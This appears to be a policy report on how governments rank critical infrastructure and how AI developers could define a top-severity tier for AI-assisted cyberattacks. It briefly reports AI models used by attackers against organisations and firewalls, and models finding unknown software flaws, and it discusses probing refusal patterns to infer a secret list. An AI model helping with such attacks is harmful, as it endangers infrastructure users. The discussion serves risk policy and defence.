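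Navigation satellites also supply the precise time that mobile networks, power grids and stock exchanges use to keep their equipment synchronised. The American system, GPS, has about 30 working satellites. Losing them would not stop every service immediately, because many sites have their own accurate clocks, though these drift out of step over hours or weeks. Many phones and other devices can also use the European, Russian or Chinese systems.

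Estimates of the cost of losing satellite navigation vary considerably. A 2019 study by the research institute RTI International, for an American standards agency, estimated that a 30-day GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. British consultants estimated in 2023 that losing all satellite navigation for a week would cost the United Kingdom £7.6 billion, slightly more per day, even though the British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one. Some of the gap exists because the British study covers every satellite navigation system, but much of it must reflect different assumptions about how well people would cope.

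### When one sector's failure causes another's

Small assets can contribute to a catastrophe if larger ones depend on them. During the Texas freeze, many power stations ran on natural gas, and some of the equipment that produced and moved the gas ran on electricity. When operators cut power to save the grid, they also cut it to some gas facilities. Those facilities supplied less gas, so more power stations had to reduce output, and operators had to keep more customers disconnected.

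The cold started the blackout, and this loop made it worse. Problems with natural gas fuel caused about 27 per cent of the power station failures that FERC and NERC examined, but much of the gas shortage came from frozen wells rather than lost electricity. A gas compressor that seems unimportant in normal weather can still become critical if it supplies one of the last power stations running.

The failures also spread beyond the energy sector. One Texas city lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. As much as 80 per cent of the state's capacity to make basic chemicals was offline after the storm, and Texas has nearly three-quarters of the country's total. An analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas predicted that the effects on supply chains would last until the end of the year.

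Dependence on electricity can also affect how well officials understand a disaster. In Spain, the blackout interrupted the electronic death notices that García-García and colleagues needed, and the backlog took days to arrive. The final count was unaffected, but officials had less information when it would have been most useful.

Whether a failure spreads depends a great deal on how long it lasts, so two outages that begin with the same assets failing can have very different results. A hospital with two days of generator fuel can get through the Iberian blackout, but it would need a fuel delivery to get through a four-day outage. The pumps at the fuel depot and the phones staff would use to order the fuel may also need electricity.

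### When one flaw affects many places

Small assets can also cause a catastrophe if a shared weakness makes many of them fail together. Suppose 1,000 small water utilities each serve 5,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten utilities will fail in a typical year, affecting 50,000 people, and the chance of as many as 50 failing is negligible.

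Now suppose that the utilities all use the same control software, and that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone finds a flaw in it and exploits it at every utility. The average number of failures is still ten a year, but they all happen in about one year in 100, when five million people lose their water at once. A regulator who looked at each utility separately would see the same risk in both cases.

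The Texas freeze exposed a shared weakness of this sort. Across the region, 1,045 generating units failed, reduced their output or did not start, and freezing caused 44 per cent of these problems. In most of the freezing cases, the temperature was still above the minimum that the unit's owner had said it could withstand. Planners had expected some plants to break down, but not so many at once for the same reason.

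NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update show that software can fail in the same way across many industries. However, similar industrial sites are much harder to disable together than similar computers. Two water utilities may use the same controller but connect it to different pumps, with different alarms and manual valves, so an attack that floods a basement in one town might do nothing in the next. This variety is probably one reason no attack has yet sabotaged hundreds of industrial sites at the same time.

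Simultaneous failures also put more strain on repair crews. When attackers disabled a controller in Aliquippa, staff ran the pumping station by hand. If this happened in 1,000 towns at once, each would need enough trained people to do the same, possibly for weeks, and all would need replacement parts from the same few suppliers.

### What AI adds

Before AI agents, an attacker who wanted to hit 1,000 organisations could release malware that spread automatically, like NotPetya, but had little control over what it did in each place. The other main option was to have a person study each victim separately, which took so long that few groups could manage more than a handful at once. AI could let attackers reach as many organisations as self-spreading malware does, while planning each attack with some of the care a person would take.

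Evidence of this is growing in ordinary break-ins. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skill had used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks.

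In the Amazon case, one person or a very small group reached a number of victims that would once have required a larger team. But the attacker relied on poor security, not new flaws, and generally gave up on well-defended targets. That is less reassuring for small utilities, which often have poor security, than for a large bank.

The risk also depends on the discovery of new flaws in widely shared software. OpenAI's browser tests showed that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in the kind of software that very many organisations use. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, which suggests that good defences still help, but many small organisations don't have them.

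None of this evidence involves large-scale physical sabotage. An AI agent that gets into 500 utilities would still have to understand 500 different arrangements of machinery, and a mistake might trip a safety device or alert the staff. AI can probably speed up that work too, because an agent can read manuals and control programs far faster than an engineer. It is hard to tell how much it would help from tests on browsers and office networks.

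AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. But an organisation benefits only once it installs the repair, and a small water utility may take months to do that, particularly if it has to stop the plant first. Publishing a repair can also help attackers work out the flaw. In the short run, AI could therefore increase the danger to small organisations that are slow to install repairs, even while it makes the largest ones safer.

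For now, the case that AI makes simultaneous failures more likely is much stronger for failures that cause financial losses than for those that cause deaths. If an attacker used AI to disable 1,000 medium-sized companies and each lost $1 million on average, the losses would total $1 billion, even if no single attack was unusual. Killing thousands of people by attacking small assets would be much harder, because the attacker would have to defeat local safety systems in many places and keep services down until boiling water, moving patients and running equipment by hand no longer worked.

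## How have governments picked out the most critical assets?

Some governments ask officials to nominate important assets, then judge each one. Others publish a numerical rule, such as the number of people served, and apply it to every asset of a given kind. Nomination can produce a short list, but governments usually keep such lists secret, so AI developers can't test models against them. Public rules are more useful to developers, although they cover only some industries and tend to miss simultaneous attacks on many small assets.

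### 77,069 assets and a petting zoo

In 2003, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) identified 160 assets whose loss could kill a great many people or badly damage the economy. Less than three years later, the department's National Asset Database had 77,069 entries. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) describes how the list grew.

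| Date | Assets | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2003 | 160 | Officials looked for mass casualties or major economic damage |
| Later in 2003 | 1,849 | Congress pressed for a prioritised list, and officials added more sites |
| February 2004 | 28,368 | The department added the results of a request to state and local governments |
| January 2006 | 77,069 | Another request to the states brought in 48,701 more |

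The 2003 request gave states very little guidance. It told them to consider anything whose loss would be "catastrophic" for lives or the economy, and listed some types of facility. The states' submissions included a petting zoo, a bean festival, a flea market and a parade of mules.

The guidelines for the 2004 request were better and included some numerical thresholds, such as more than 225,000 barrels a day for refineries. But DHS kept the criteria general because it wanted states to submit anything they thought important, and it then included every asset they submitted, even those that missed the thresholds. For example, only 399 of the 3,773 shopping malls in the database met the criterion of more than a million square feet.

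The states also interpreted the request very differently. Indiana had 8,591 assets in the database, more than any other state, while California had 3,212 and Vermont 70. New York listed 739 subway stations separately, but California listed the San Francisco Bay Area's whole rail system as one item. New York, the country's financial centre, had only 2 per cent of the banking and finance assets.

Robert Stephan, the DHS official responsible for infrastructure protection, replied that the inspector general had missed the database's purpose. In *Opinion/Editorial by Col. Robert Stephan, USAF (Ret.)*, he argued that officials need data on many kinds of facility when a hurricane or earthquake strikes. This is a reasonable defence of a large inventory. The inspector general acknowledged that the department had never meant the database to rank assets, and the states had marked 32,631 entries as not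 nationally significant.

However, many critics assumed the database was, or should have been, a list of the country's most critical assets, according to the Congressional Research Service. The confusion was understandable, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was also deciding how to share out security grants. CBS News reported the findings shortly after DHS announced a 40 per cent cut in grants to New York and Washington, the two cities attacked on 11 September 2001. Using a sector list to measure severity in an AI document is much the same mistake.

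### Thresholds for a catastrophe

In 2007, Congress required DHS to keep two separate records: a broad national database and a single prioritised list of assets whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. The prioritised list comes from the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, which CISA now runs. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) explains how an asset gets onto it:

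1. A state or another partner nominates the asset, describes an event that could disable it, and estimates the consequences.
2. CISA compares the estimates with thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and harm to national security.
3. If the asset exceeds the highest thresholds in at least two of these four categories, CISA puts it in Level 1. Most of the others it accepts go into Level 2.

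Level 1 is for assets whose loss could be comparable to Hurricane Katrina or the 11 September attacks. CISA can also list a cluster of sites if losing them all would exceed the thresholds, even though losing any one would not. DHS recognised the need for this in 2008, when two hurricanes damaged a group of refineries and disrupted supplies of petrochemicals that many industries used.

In May 2021 the list contained 1,404 assets, 88 of them in Level 1. The full list was less than 2 per cent of the size of the old database, which is probably about right for a severity tier. The method also measures consequences directly, so a casino or a petting zoo would be unlikely to qualify.

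### Why officials rarely used the list

Despite these improvements, GAO found that few people who worked on infrastructure protection used the prioritised list. Nine of the twelve CISA officials and all ten infrastructure stakeholders it interviewed, including state and industry representatives, questioned the list's relevance or usefulness. The sample was small, but it included people who were supposed to rely on the list.

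The most common complaint was that the thresholds suited a bomb or a hurricane better than a cyberattack. CISA officials gave the example of a large transformer on the electricity grid. Losing one might not exceed any threshold, but an attacker who exploited the same weakness in many transformers could cause a national emergency. The cluster rule covered several sites failing in one event, but not a prolonged attack that spread from one organisation to another.

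The list also gave too little weight to dependencies. Before a major hurricane in 2017, water officials found that it included important hospitals but not the water systems those hospitals needed to stay open. CISA sometimes asked nominators for more evidence that deaths would be "prompt", which might have made it harder to list assets whose loss would kill people gradually, such as a heating network in winter.

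Estimating the consequences was hard too. One CISA adviser called the figures "a total guess" and said headquarters had allowed two weeks to check dozens of assets. CISA replied that its regional staff only had to confirm that the assets were still operating under similar conditions, not check the estimates. If so, it is unclear who outside headquarters could have caught a bad estimate.

No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories sent new nominations or updates in any year from 2017 to 2021. Those that did had an incentive to nominate borderline assets, because the number of their assets on the list counted for about 10 per cent of the formula for some federal security grants. CISA rejected most of the 421 nominations it received between fiscal year 2018 and May 2021, and the list grew by only 38 assets.

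According to GAO, CISA had reviewed the thresholds by March 2024 and decided to keep them. Its guidance for fiscal year 2025 lets states nominate assets on the basis of a cyberattack. This is an improvement, but it may not solve the transformer problem, because each nomination still has to meet the same thresholds.

The list has been useful in some cases. When a hurricane approaches, CISA staff search it for vulnerable sites in the storm's path. The list seems to work best when a threat is confined to a particular area, which is rarely true of a flaw in widely used software.

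### Entities at greatest cyber risk

In February 2013, Section 9 of President Obama's Executive Order 13636 told DHS to make a list specifically of infrastructure where a cyber incident could plausibly cause a regional or national catastrophe by endangering people, damaging the economy or weakening national security. CISA's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk (“Section 9 Report”) Summary* describes how DHS works with the agencies responsible for each sector to identify the organisations on the list each year. The order requires DHS to tell owners confidentially that their infrastructure is listed and allows them to ask for reconsideration.

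This test usually suits an AI hazard definition better than any sector list does, because it concerns both cyberattacks and catastrophic consequences. But the order forbids the department to list commercial information technology products or consumer IT services. This excludes widely used browsers and operating systems, even though a flaw in one might give attackers access to many of the organisations that are listed.

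A group of CISA's outside advisers studying systemic risk also stressed the shortcomings of the process (CISA, 2023). They wanted any newer list of "systemically important entities" to replace the Section 9 list, so that companies would not have to deal with both.

The idea of systemically important entities came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to recommend cyber policy. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in 2021 that the agency was classifying organisations by "economic centrality, network centrality and logical dominance in the national critical functions" (ExecutiveGov's *Jen Easterly*). These terms roughly mean how much of the economy depends on an organisation, how many other organisations connect to it, and whether it controls systems that others rely on.

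Such a method could identify a supplier like Change Healthcare, which few people had heard of before the attack on it disrupted pharmacies across the country. But turning the three ideas into a list took a long time. In March 2023, Easterly said CISA hoped to identify the first entities by the end of September, according to Federal News Network's *CISA establishing ‘systemically important entities’ office*. President Biden ordered a list in NSM-22 in April 2024 but set no deadline. In late 2024, Federal News Network reported that CISA still had to develop the list from a new assessment of risks across the sectors.

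Congress also considered an amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2022), that would have allowed rules requiring these organisations to identify critical suppliers, software and other dependencies. That information could have helped officials find the small firms that large ones rely on, but Congress did not enact the proposal. The Trump administration later paused work on NSM-22 while it reviewed infrastructure policy.

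### Fifty-five functions without a ranking

CISA's national critical functions framework avoids some of the problems of asset lists by starting with a service, such as supplying water. Analysts divide each function into smaller functions, then identify the systems that perform them and the assets those systems need. For water, the systems are public water systems and the assets include individual treatment plants.

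CISA used the method during the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in 2021. Its analysts considered what would happen if the pipeline stayed closed, including Gulf Coast refineries running out of storage space and East Coast fuel reserves running down. From a sector label alone, they would have known only that the attack had hit energy and transportation.

However, CISA doesn't rank the functions. Two of its regional advisers told GAO that this made everything "equally critical", so they could not tell what to prioritise. CISA has also said that nearly 40 per cent of the functions are local, meaning a disruption in one place would not necessarily spread. A hazard definition that put an attack on any of the 55 functions in its top tier would therefore include many local failures, such as the loss of one town's water.

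The future of the framework is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted that NSM-22 did not mention the framework, even though the memorandum called for cross-sector risk assessments. In July 2025, CISA was still checking whether the framework's goals were consistent with President Trump's order on state and local preparedness.

### Power grids and chemical plants

Regulators of particular industries can use more precise tests because the assets have more in common. For the electricity grid, utilities sort their computer systems into high, medium and low impact using the published criteria in CIP-002, a standard from the reliability body NERC, and auditors can check the results. A computer counts only if its loss or misuse could affect grid equipment within 15 minutes, which excludes most billing and email systems.

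High-impact systems are in major control centres, including centres that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts of generation. In version 5.1a of the standard, medium-impact systems include those that could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts at one power plant and those at substations operating at 500 kilovolts or above. Most other systems on the high-voltage grid are low-impact.

For somewhat smaller substations, NERC uses a points system. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300. A substation qualifies for the medium level if its lines total more than 3,000 points and it connects to at least three other substations. Three 345-kilovolt lines exceed the points threshold with 3,900, while four 230-kilovolt lines total only 2,800.

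This points system is a much better guide to importance than the word "energy". It reflects a substation's place in the network, and an engineer can apply it without predicting how many people would die in a blackout. But the points measure a substation's size and connections, not the harm from losing it. A low-rated substation that supplies a city's only large hospital might matter more to public safety than a higher-rated one that nearby substations could replace.

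Attackers could also avoid the higher categories by disabling many small systems at once. A NERC review team examined this possibility in 2022 and recommended stronger protections for low-impact systems, without changing the boundaries between the levels. That is sensible for a regulator, which can require a little more of everyone, but a hazard definition that included only high-impact systems would still not cover such an attack.

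The American chemical-security programme, which lapsed in July 2023, combined public thresholds with a confidential ranking. Companies had to report holding more than a set amount of any of about 320 chemicals. DHS then assessed the danger from theft or deliberate release, along with other risks, and put high-risk sites in one of four tiers, with the strictest security requirements in Tier 1.

The threshold amounts depended on what an attacker might do. For chlorine, the threshold was 2,500 pounds for a release at the site but 500 pounds for theft, since a thief might use a smaller quantity as a weapon elsewhere. The release figures are mainly the relevant ones for work on AI and cyberattacks, because a hacker can't physically remove the chemical.

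Even specialists found it difficult to assign the tiers. In 2013, GAO found that DHS was treating sites as equally vulnerable and leaving out the economic effects of an attack. DHS later revised its method. The programme also exempted water treatment plants, some of which store large amounts of chlorine. An AI document that copied the programme's tiers would have the same gaps.

### Britain, Australia and Germany

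Britain defines critical national infrastructure by the consequences of losing it. The loss must be capable of causing a major detrimental impact on essential services, taking account of casualties and economic or social effects, or a significant impact on national security, defence or the functioning of the state. In 2010, the Cabinet Office also published a scale for ranking infrastructure:

| Category | Effect of losing the asset |
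|---|---|
| 5 | Catastrophic for the UK, with long-term national effects |
| 4 | Severe, possibly affecting services nationwide or for millions of people |
| 3 | Could affect a large region or many hundreds of thousands of people |
| 2 | Affects whole counties or tens of thousands of people |
| 1 | Moderate and probably local, affecting thousands of people |
| 0 | Minor on a national scale |

The scale is based on effects on services, the economy and human life. Unlike a list of sectors, it distinguishes a village pumping station from a reservoir that supplies a large city. The wording leaves some room for judgement, but a developer could probably decide whether a test scenario was closer to Category 1 or Category 4.

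The scale still measures the loss of essential services, so it might miss costly attacks that don't disrupt them, such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover. The government keeps the locations and rankings of its most important assets confidential, so the public can't see how officials apply the published scale.

Australia selects its "Systems of National Significance" from assets that its security law already covers. The home affairs minister considers how much other critical assets depend on an asset, and how disrupting it would affect social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister can then declare it nationally significant, and the government can require its owner to plan for cyber incidents, hold exercises and look for weaknesses.

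By 2024 the government had declared about 200 such systems, in industries including energy, communications and finance. It does not name them, and disclosing a declaration without authorisation can be a crime. This scheme may be the closest existing match for a top tier, because it accounts for dependencies and yields a short list. But an outsider can't reliably reproduce the minister's choices without numerical thresholds or published examples.

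Germany, by contrast, uses a public threshold. An installation generally counts as critical if at least 500,000 people depend on it. Officials convert this into quantities that a company can measure. For example, at 44 cubic metres of drinking water per person per year, 500,000 people use 22 million cubic metres, so a waterworks that supplies that much is critical. For electricity distribution, the equivalent is 3,700 gigawatt-hours a year.

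The conversion isn't always straightforward. Hospitals qualify at 30,000 inpatient cases a year, which doesn't measure how many people depend on them. In 2022 the government cut the threshold for power stations from the original 420 megawatts to 104. Setting the thresholds therefore involves judgement, but anyone can see and dispute them.

Half a million people is also a high threshold for some kinds of harm. In January 2026, an arson attack on power cables in Berlin cut off about 45,000 households, some of them for several days in freezing weather. The city's grid operator serves far more than 500,000 people, so its network is critical under the German rule, but far fewer people lost power. Definitions should therefore keep a threshold for an asset's size separate from a threshold for the harm an attack causes.

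### Finding the EU's critical entities

Under the EU's CER directive, each government had until 17 January 2026 to assess the risks to essential services, and then six months to identify its critical entities. The directive's test is "significant disruptive effects", either on the entity's own service or on other essential services that depend on it.

The factors governments must consider under the directive include the number of users and the isolation of islands and of remote or mountainous areas. A small power plant that is the only one on an island could therefore be a critical entity, even though it would serve far fewer people than the German threshold of 500,000.

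A government must notify an organisation within a month of identifying it as critical, and most of the organisation's duties begin ten months after that. Governments must also tell the European Commission how many critical entities they have in each sector and which thresholds they used, if any. They must review their lists at least every four years. An organisation that provides the same or similar essential services in at least six member states can receive extra support and scrutiny from the Commission.

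Many governments were behind schedule before they began identifying critical entities. They were supposed to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but in November the Commission opened proceedings against 24 of the 27 member states for not reporting that they had fully done so. Germany's parliament did not pass its main implementing law until January 2026, which left German authorities less than six months to identify critical entities, though they could build on their existing thresholds.

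Outsiders can't easily tell how many governments met the deadline of 17 July 2026, because the directive doesn't require them to publish the names of the entities they choose. A total for each sector wouldn't show whether they had chosen well. Under the EU's previous directive, from 2008, governments designated only 94 pieces of infrastructure as critical to Europe, about two-thirds of them in three countries. As with the American states, the uneven spread probably reflected how much effort officials made more than real differences in risk.

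### Secret lists and public rules

Governments have a good reason to keep these lists secret, since a ranked list would help an attacker choose targets. But an AI developer has to decide whether a model is dangerous before releasing it, and can't base that decision on a list it isn't allowed to see. Governments often keep the criteria and the names of the assets secret to different degrees.

| Method | Public criteria? | Public names? | Most plausible use in an AI document |
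|---|---|---|---|
| US prioritised assets | Categories of harm, but not the thresholds | No | Checking a victim after an attack |
| Section 9 and systemically important entities | General tests only | No | Checking a victim after an attack |
| US national critical functions | Yes, but without a ranking | Not applicable | Finding dependencies for a test scenario |
| US grid ratings | Yes | No | Defining important electricity targets |
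| US chemical tiers | Chemicals and amounts, but not full tier rules | No | Choosing test scenarios, with updated data |
| UK criticality scale | Yes, mostly in words | No | Ranking the effects of an attack |
| Australia's nationally significant systems | General factors only | No | Checking a victim after an attack |
| Germany's 500,000-person rule | Yes | Not generally | Setting a size threshold for essential services |
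| EU critical entities | General factors; national thresholds vary | Not generally | Checking a victim after an attack |

A government could show a secret list to a few employees of an AI developer who have security clearance. They might then train a model to refuse requests that involve the listed assets, but this could reveal the list. An attacker could ask the same question about hundreds of power stations and see which ones drew the most refusals. Refusing help with attacks on all power stations would avoid this problem and make the list unnecessary.

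Government testers could instead keep the list secret and test the model themselves. This might work for a few major developers, but most other developers couldn't check their own models during training, and outsiders would have trouble challenging the result. A model that could break into a listed power station could probably also break into an unlisted one with the same equipment, so the names would add little to a test of hacking ability.

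Secret lists are more useful after an attack. If an AI company reported that its model had helped someone break into an Australian power company, officials could check whether the target was listed as nationally significant and decide how urgently to respond, without the AI company needing to know the result. But a law that set a shorter reporting deadline for listed victims would be unfair unless the AI company could find out which deadline applied.

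The grid ratings and the German rule seem the most useful for decisions about releasing a model. A developer could build a simulated control centre that met NERC's high-impact criteria, or a simulated waterworks serving 500,000 people, without knowing the names of any real facilities. Outsiders could also check the results more easily than a claim about "critical systems".

Neither method is complete. Many assets have no simple measure of capacity like a megawatt rating, and a service's size is a poor guide to the harm from a chemical leak or a dam failure. Both methods also assess assets one at a time. An attacker who disabled 20 water utilities, each serving 30,000 people, would cut off water to 600,000 people, even though each utility is below the German threshold. A definition could include this attack by counting the total number of people who lost water across all the utilities.

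## How can a hazard definition use a list and keep a severity tier?

A hazard definition can use a sector list to set which attacks it covers and a separate test of harm to pick out the few that belong in the top tier. If drafters use the list for both purposes, almost every attack ends up in the top tier. The test is the hard part, because a developer has to apply it before releasing a model, when there is no harm to measure.

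### The case for a broad list

Broad lists have real advantages, and most of them have nothing to do with severity.

An official list already has a legal meaning, while a new phrase can cause confusion. In August 2022, Lloyd's told its underwriters to exclude from cyber policies any losses from war, or from state-backed attacks that "significantly impair" a state's ability to function or its security. Many underwriters adopted a model clause that refers to a "major detrimental impact" but doesn't define it. Dyson (2023), writing for S&P Global, describes the confusion that followed among brokers and clients. Whether or not a rule has severity tiers, a drafter who cites the sixteen American sectors can at least avoid an argument about which industries it covers.

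A list also gives AI companies and infrastructure regulators a shared vocabulary. President Obama's 2016 directive on cyber incidents (copy at the National Security Archive) brings a sector's lead agency into the response when a significant incident affects that sector. If an AI company reports a break-in at a waterworks under the sector's official name, officials know which agency to call. They don't need a severity tier for this, because small break-ins need a response too.

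Naming sectors gives attackers no new information, but naming the most important power stations might. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar concern about databases of ways to misuse AI, and advises the databases' owners to consider limiting public access. This concern is a good reason not to publish the names of critical assets, but it doesn't apply to a numerical threshold, which, like a list of sectors, doesn't identify any targets.

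Developers can also use sector names to write a simple rule for refusing harmful requests. A chatbot has to answer within seconds and usually can't tell how large a target is, so "don't help anyone break into a hospital or a power company" is more practical than asking it to estimate casualties. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI's 2025 framework relied on a "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse and did not yet have a cyber threshold. A refusal rule works without a severity tier, but a developer can't use it to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

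The list doesn't add much to such a rule, because a chatbot shouldn't help anyone break into a furniture shop either. The list may be more useful for ambiguous requests, such as detailed questions about the controllers in water plants. A developer could add extra checks to those requests, with some inconvenience to the engineers who run the plants.

Of these arguments, only caution about cascades directly supports a broad top tier. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry on electricity, in the British government's register of national risks, warns that a failure of the transmission system could severely disrupt other critical systems. Small assets can contribute to such a failure, as the gas facilities in Texas did, and officials often can't identify those assets beforehand.

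That is a good reason to make developers consider attacks on every sector, but a weaker reason to treat every such attack as a catastrophe, because the danger comes from the other failures an attack causes. A definition can account for those failures directly by counting the harm to the victim and everyone who depends on it.

### Six sample clauses

Each clause below defines a "catastrophic cyberattack". A framework could then put a model in its top tier if the model would materially help someone carry out such an attack.

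| Design | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Bare list | A cyberattack on an organisation in a listed critical infrastructure sector. |
| List with a qualifier | A cyberattack on an organisation in a listed sector that has a debilitating effect on national security, the national economy, or public health or safety. |
| List with a consequence threshold | A cyberattack on an organisation in a listed sector that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in economic loss. |
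| Designated entities only | A cyberattack on an organisation that the government has designated as systemically important. |
| Loss of a named function | A cyberattack that deprives at least 500,000 people of electricity, drinking water or hospital care for at least 24 hours. |
| Consequence threshold, no list | A cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in economic loss. |

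Some AI companies already use similar wording. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI defines catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The cyber part of that definition combines a target with a consequence threshold. Magic, which develops AI for programming, comes closer to naming a target alone. One of its tests is whether a model would give a talented computer science student a substantial chance of "breaking critical infrastructure", though "breaking" implies some damage.

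### Five cases

Four of the test cases are real attacks, and the fifth is invented:

- **Casino:** MGM Resorts, which lost about $100 million.
- **Small water utility:** Aliquippa, where no customers lost water.
- **National claims processor:** Change Healthcare, whose owner lost about $3.1 billion.
- **Car maker:** Jaguar Land Rover, where the cost was £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion.
- **Regional power failure:** an imaginary attack that cuts off three million people for three days in winter, kills 80 and costs $5 billion.

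For the comparison, suppose all five happen in a country that uses the American list minus critical manufacturing. The list then covers every victim except the car maker.

Identifying a definition's errors requires some view of which incidents belong in the top tier. The power failure surely does, and the attacks on the casino and the water utility surely don't. The other two are harder to place because their known harm was mostly financial. But they cost similar amounts, so a definition shouldn't include only one of them without a good reason.

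| Design | Casino | Water utility | Claims processor | Car maker | Power failure | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Includes minor attacks; omits a very costly one |
| List with a qualifier | No | No | Unclear | No | Probably | Readers can disagree about the serious cases |
| List with a threshold | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Treats two similar losses differently |
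| Designated entities only | Probably not | No | Only if officials had listed it | Probably not | Probably | Depends on a secret list; includes minor attacks on listed organisations |
| Loss of a named function | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Can miss financial disasters and short, very wide outages |
| Threshold, no list | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in these cases, but someone has to forecast the harm |

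The qualifier excludes the two minor attacks, so it is a large improvement on the bare list. It works less well near the boundary, where a definition matters most. A company that wanted to release a model could argue that a three-day power cut affecting three million people would not debilitate the country, because they are less than 1 per cent of the American population. Most regulators would probably disagree, but the clause contains no figure they could cite.

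Designation depends on officials identifying the right organisations beforehand, and they might well have missed Change Healthcare. The sample clause also covers any attack on a designated organisation, so the theft of a few staff emails from a grid operator would count as a catastrophe. Requiring the attack to disrupt the organisation's services would fix this, but developers still couldn't see the list.

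The two clauses with consequence thresholds treat only the car maker differently. Adding a list to a threshold can only remove attacks, because any attack that meets both conditions also meets the threshold alone. The list improves the top tier only if the attacks it removes don't belong there. A list as broad as the American one removes very few attacks, but a narrower list can remove one that costs billions.

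The threshold without a list gives plausible results in all five cases, partly because $1 billion happens to fall between the casino's losses and the car maker's. If the threshold were $4 billion, the claims processor and the car maker would no longer qualify, but the power failure still would. That might be reasonable for a stricter tier, and it would at least treat the two similar losses the same way.

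### Counting people and hours

The function clause clearly classifies the casino, the water utility and the power failure. It excludes the car maker because nobody lost a service on the list. This seems right if the tier is meant to cover the loss of things people need to live, but wrong if it is also meant to cover economic disasters.

The claims processor is harder to classify because the attack may have delayed some treatment, but most hospitals stayed open. Drafters could add "processing health insurance claims" to the clause, but they would have to think of it before the attack, much as they would have to think of designating the company.

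The number of hours also matters. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal may have killed 150 or more people, but most customers had power again within 24 hours. Whether the sample clause would cover a similar attack depends on how many people waited longest for power. A second threshold, such as five million people for six hours, would remove the doubt.

Separate minimums for people and hours distinguish outages that a single total of person-hours would treat as equal. The sample clause's minimums, 500,000 people and 24 hours, multiply to 12 million person-hours. If 12 million people lose power for one hour, the total is the same, but they are in much less danger, since few homes get cold and few medical batteries run out in an hour.

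### What existing severity scales offer

Governments and insurers already grade cyber incidents, and their scales mostly rely on consequences, even where they also refer to infrastructure or essential services.

| Scale | What the highest level requires |
|---|---|
| US cyber incident severity schema | An imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, stable government or American lives |
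| UK incident categories | Sustained disruption of essential services, or an effect on national security, leading to severe economic or social consequences or loss of life |
| UK Cyber Monitoring Centre | More than £5 billion in losses and more than 136,000 affected organisations |
| Lloyd's model exclusion | A major detrimental impact on how a state functions, through disruption of an essential service, or on its security or defence |

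The word "imminent" in the American schema is useful because an attack could qualify for the top level when the attacker controls a power grid but hasn't yet switched it off. The reference to "wide-scale" services also excludes a brief failure at one pumping station. But the schema doesn't say how many lives must be at risk, so a threat to one person could arguably meet the test.

CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* describe the factors behind the rating, including how hard recovery will be, how much other sectors depend on the victim, and what would happen nationally if the victim stopped working altogether. CISA also records how far the attackers got, on a scale that runs from the edge of a business network, through industrial controllers, to safety systems such as fire suppression. This gives a developer a much better idea of what to test than a sector's name does.

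An AI definition shouldn't combine these factors the way CISA does, because an average can hide a single alarming result. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, CISA's scoring system calculates a weighted average of the factors, from 0 to 100. In a hypothetical case where potential national impact has 30 per cent of the weight and scores 100, while everything else averages 20, the total is only 44. A tier for catastrophes would do better to let one extreme consequence qualify a hazard.

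**The British cyber incident categories** show that a top tier can stay nearly empty. The same six categories apply to government, infrastructure, charities, schools, small businesses and individuals, according to the official text reproduced in WiredGov's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*. In the year to August 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported the response to 429 incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* reports that the NCSC put 204 of them in the top three categories and none in Category 1, the highest.

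The NCSC keeps Category 1 rare partly by using judgement. The category's wording, read literally, might cover the Synnovis attack, which disrupted London hospitals for months and contributed to a death. An agency that handles a few hundred incidents a year can apply such wording sensibly, but a company deciding whether to sell its own product has a motive to read it narrowly. A definition for AI developers probably needs to specify a number of deaths instead of just "loss of life".

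The Cyber Monitoring Centre publishes its numbers. It counts organisations that lose at least £1,000 as affected, according to IT Brew (2025), and a committee of experts estimates the totals. The centre rated the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one event. The American government's definition of a significant incident similarly includes "a group of related cyber incidents", as quoted in FEMA's *Presidential Policy Directive (PPD) 41*. An AI definition could borrow this rule to cover a series of small attacks.

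The centre's scale needs an addition before anyone uses it for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*, it leaves out fines, liability and the effects on individuals, partly because those figures aren't available soon after an event. An attack that killed 500 hospital patients could therefore get a low rating if it cost little. The threshold for the scale's top category is also extremely high. The Jaguar Land Rover attack was only in Category 3, which covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion.

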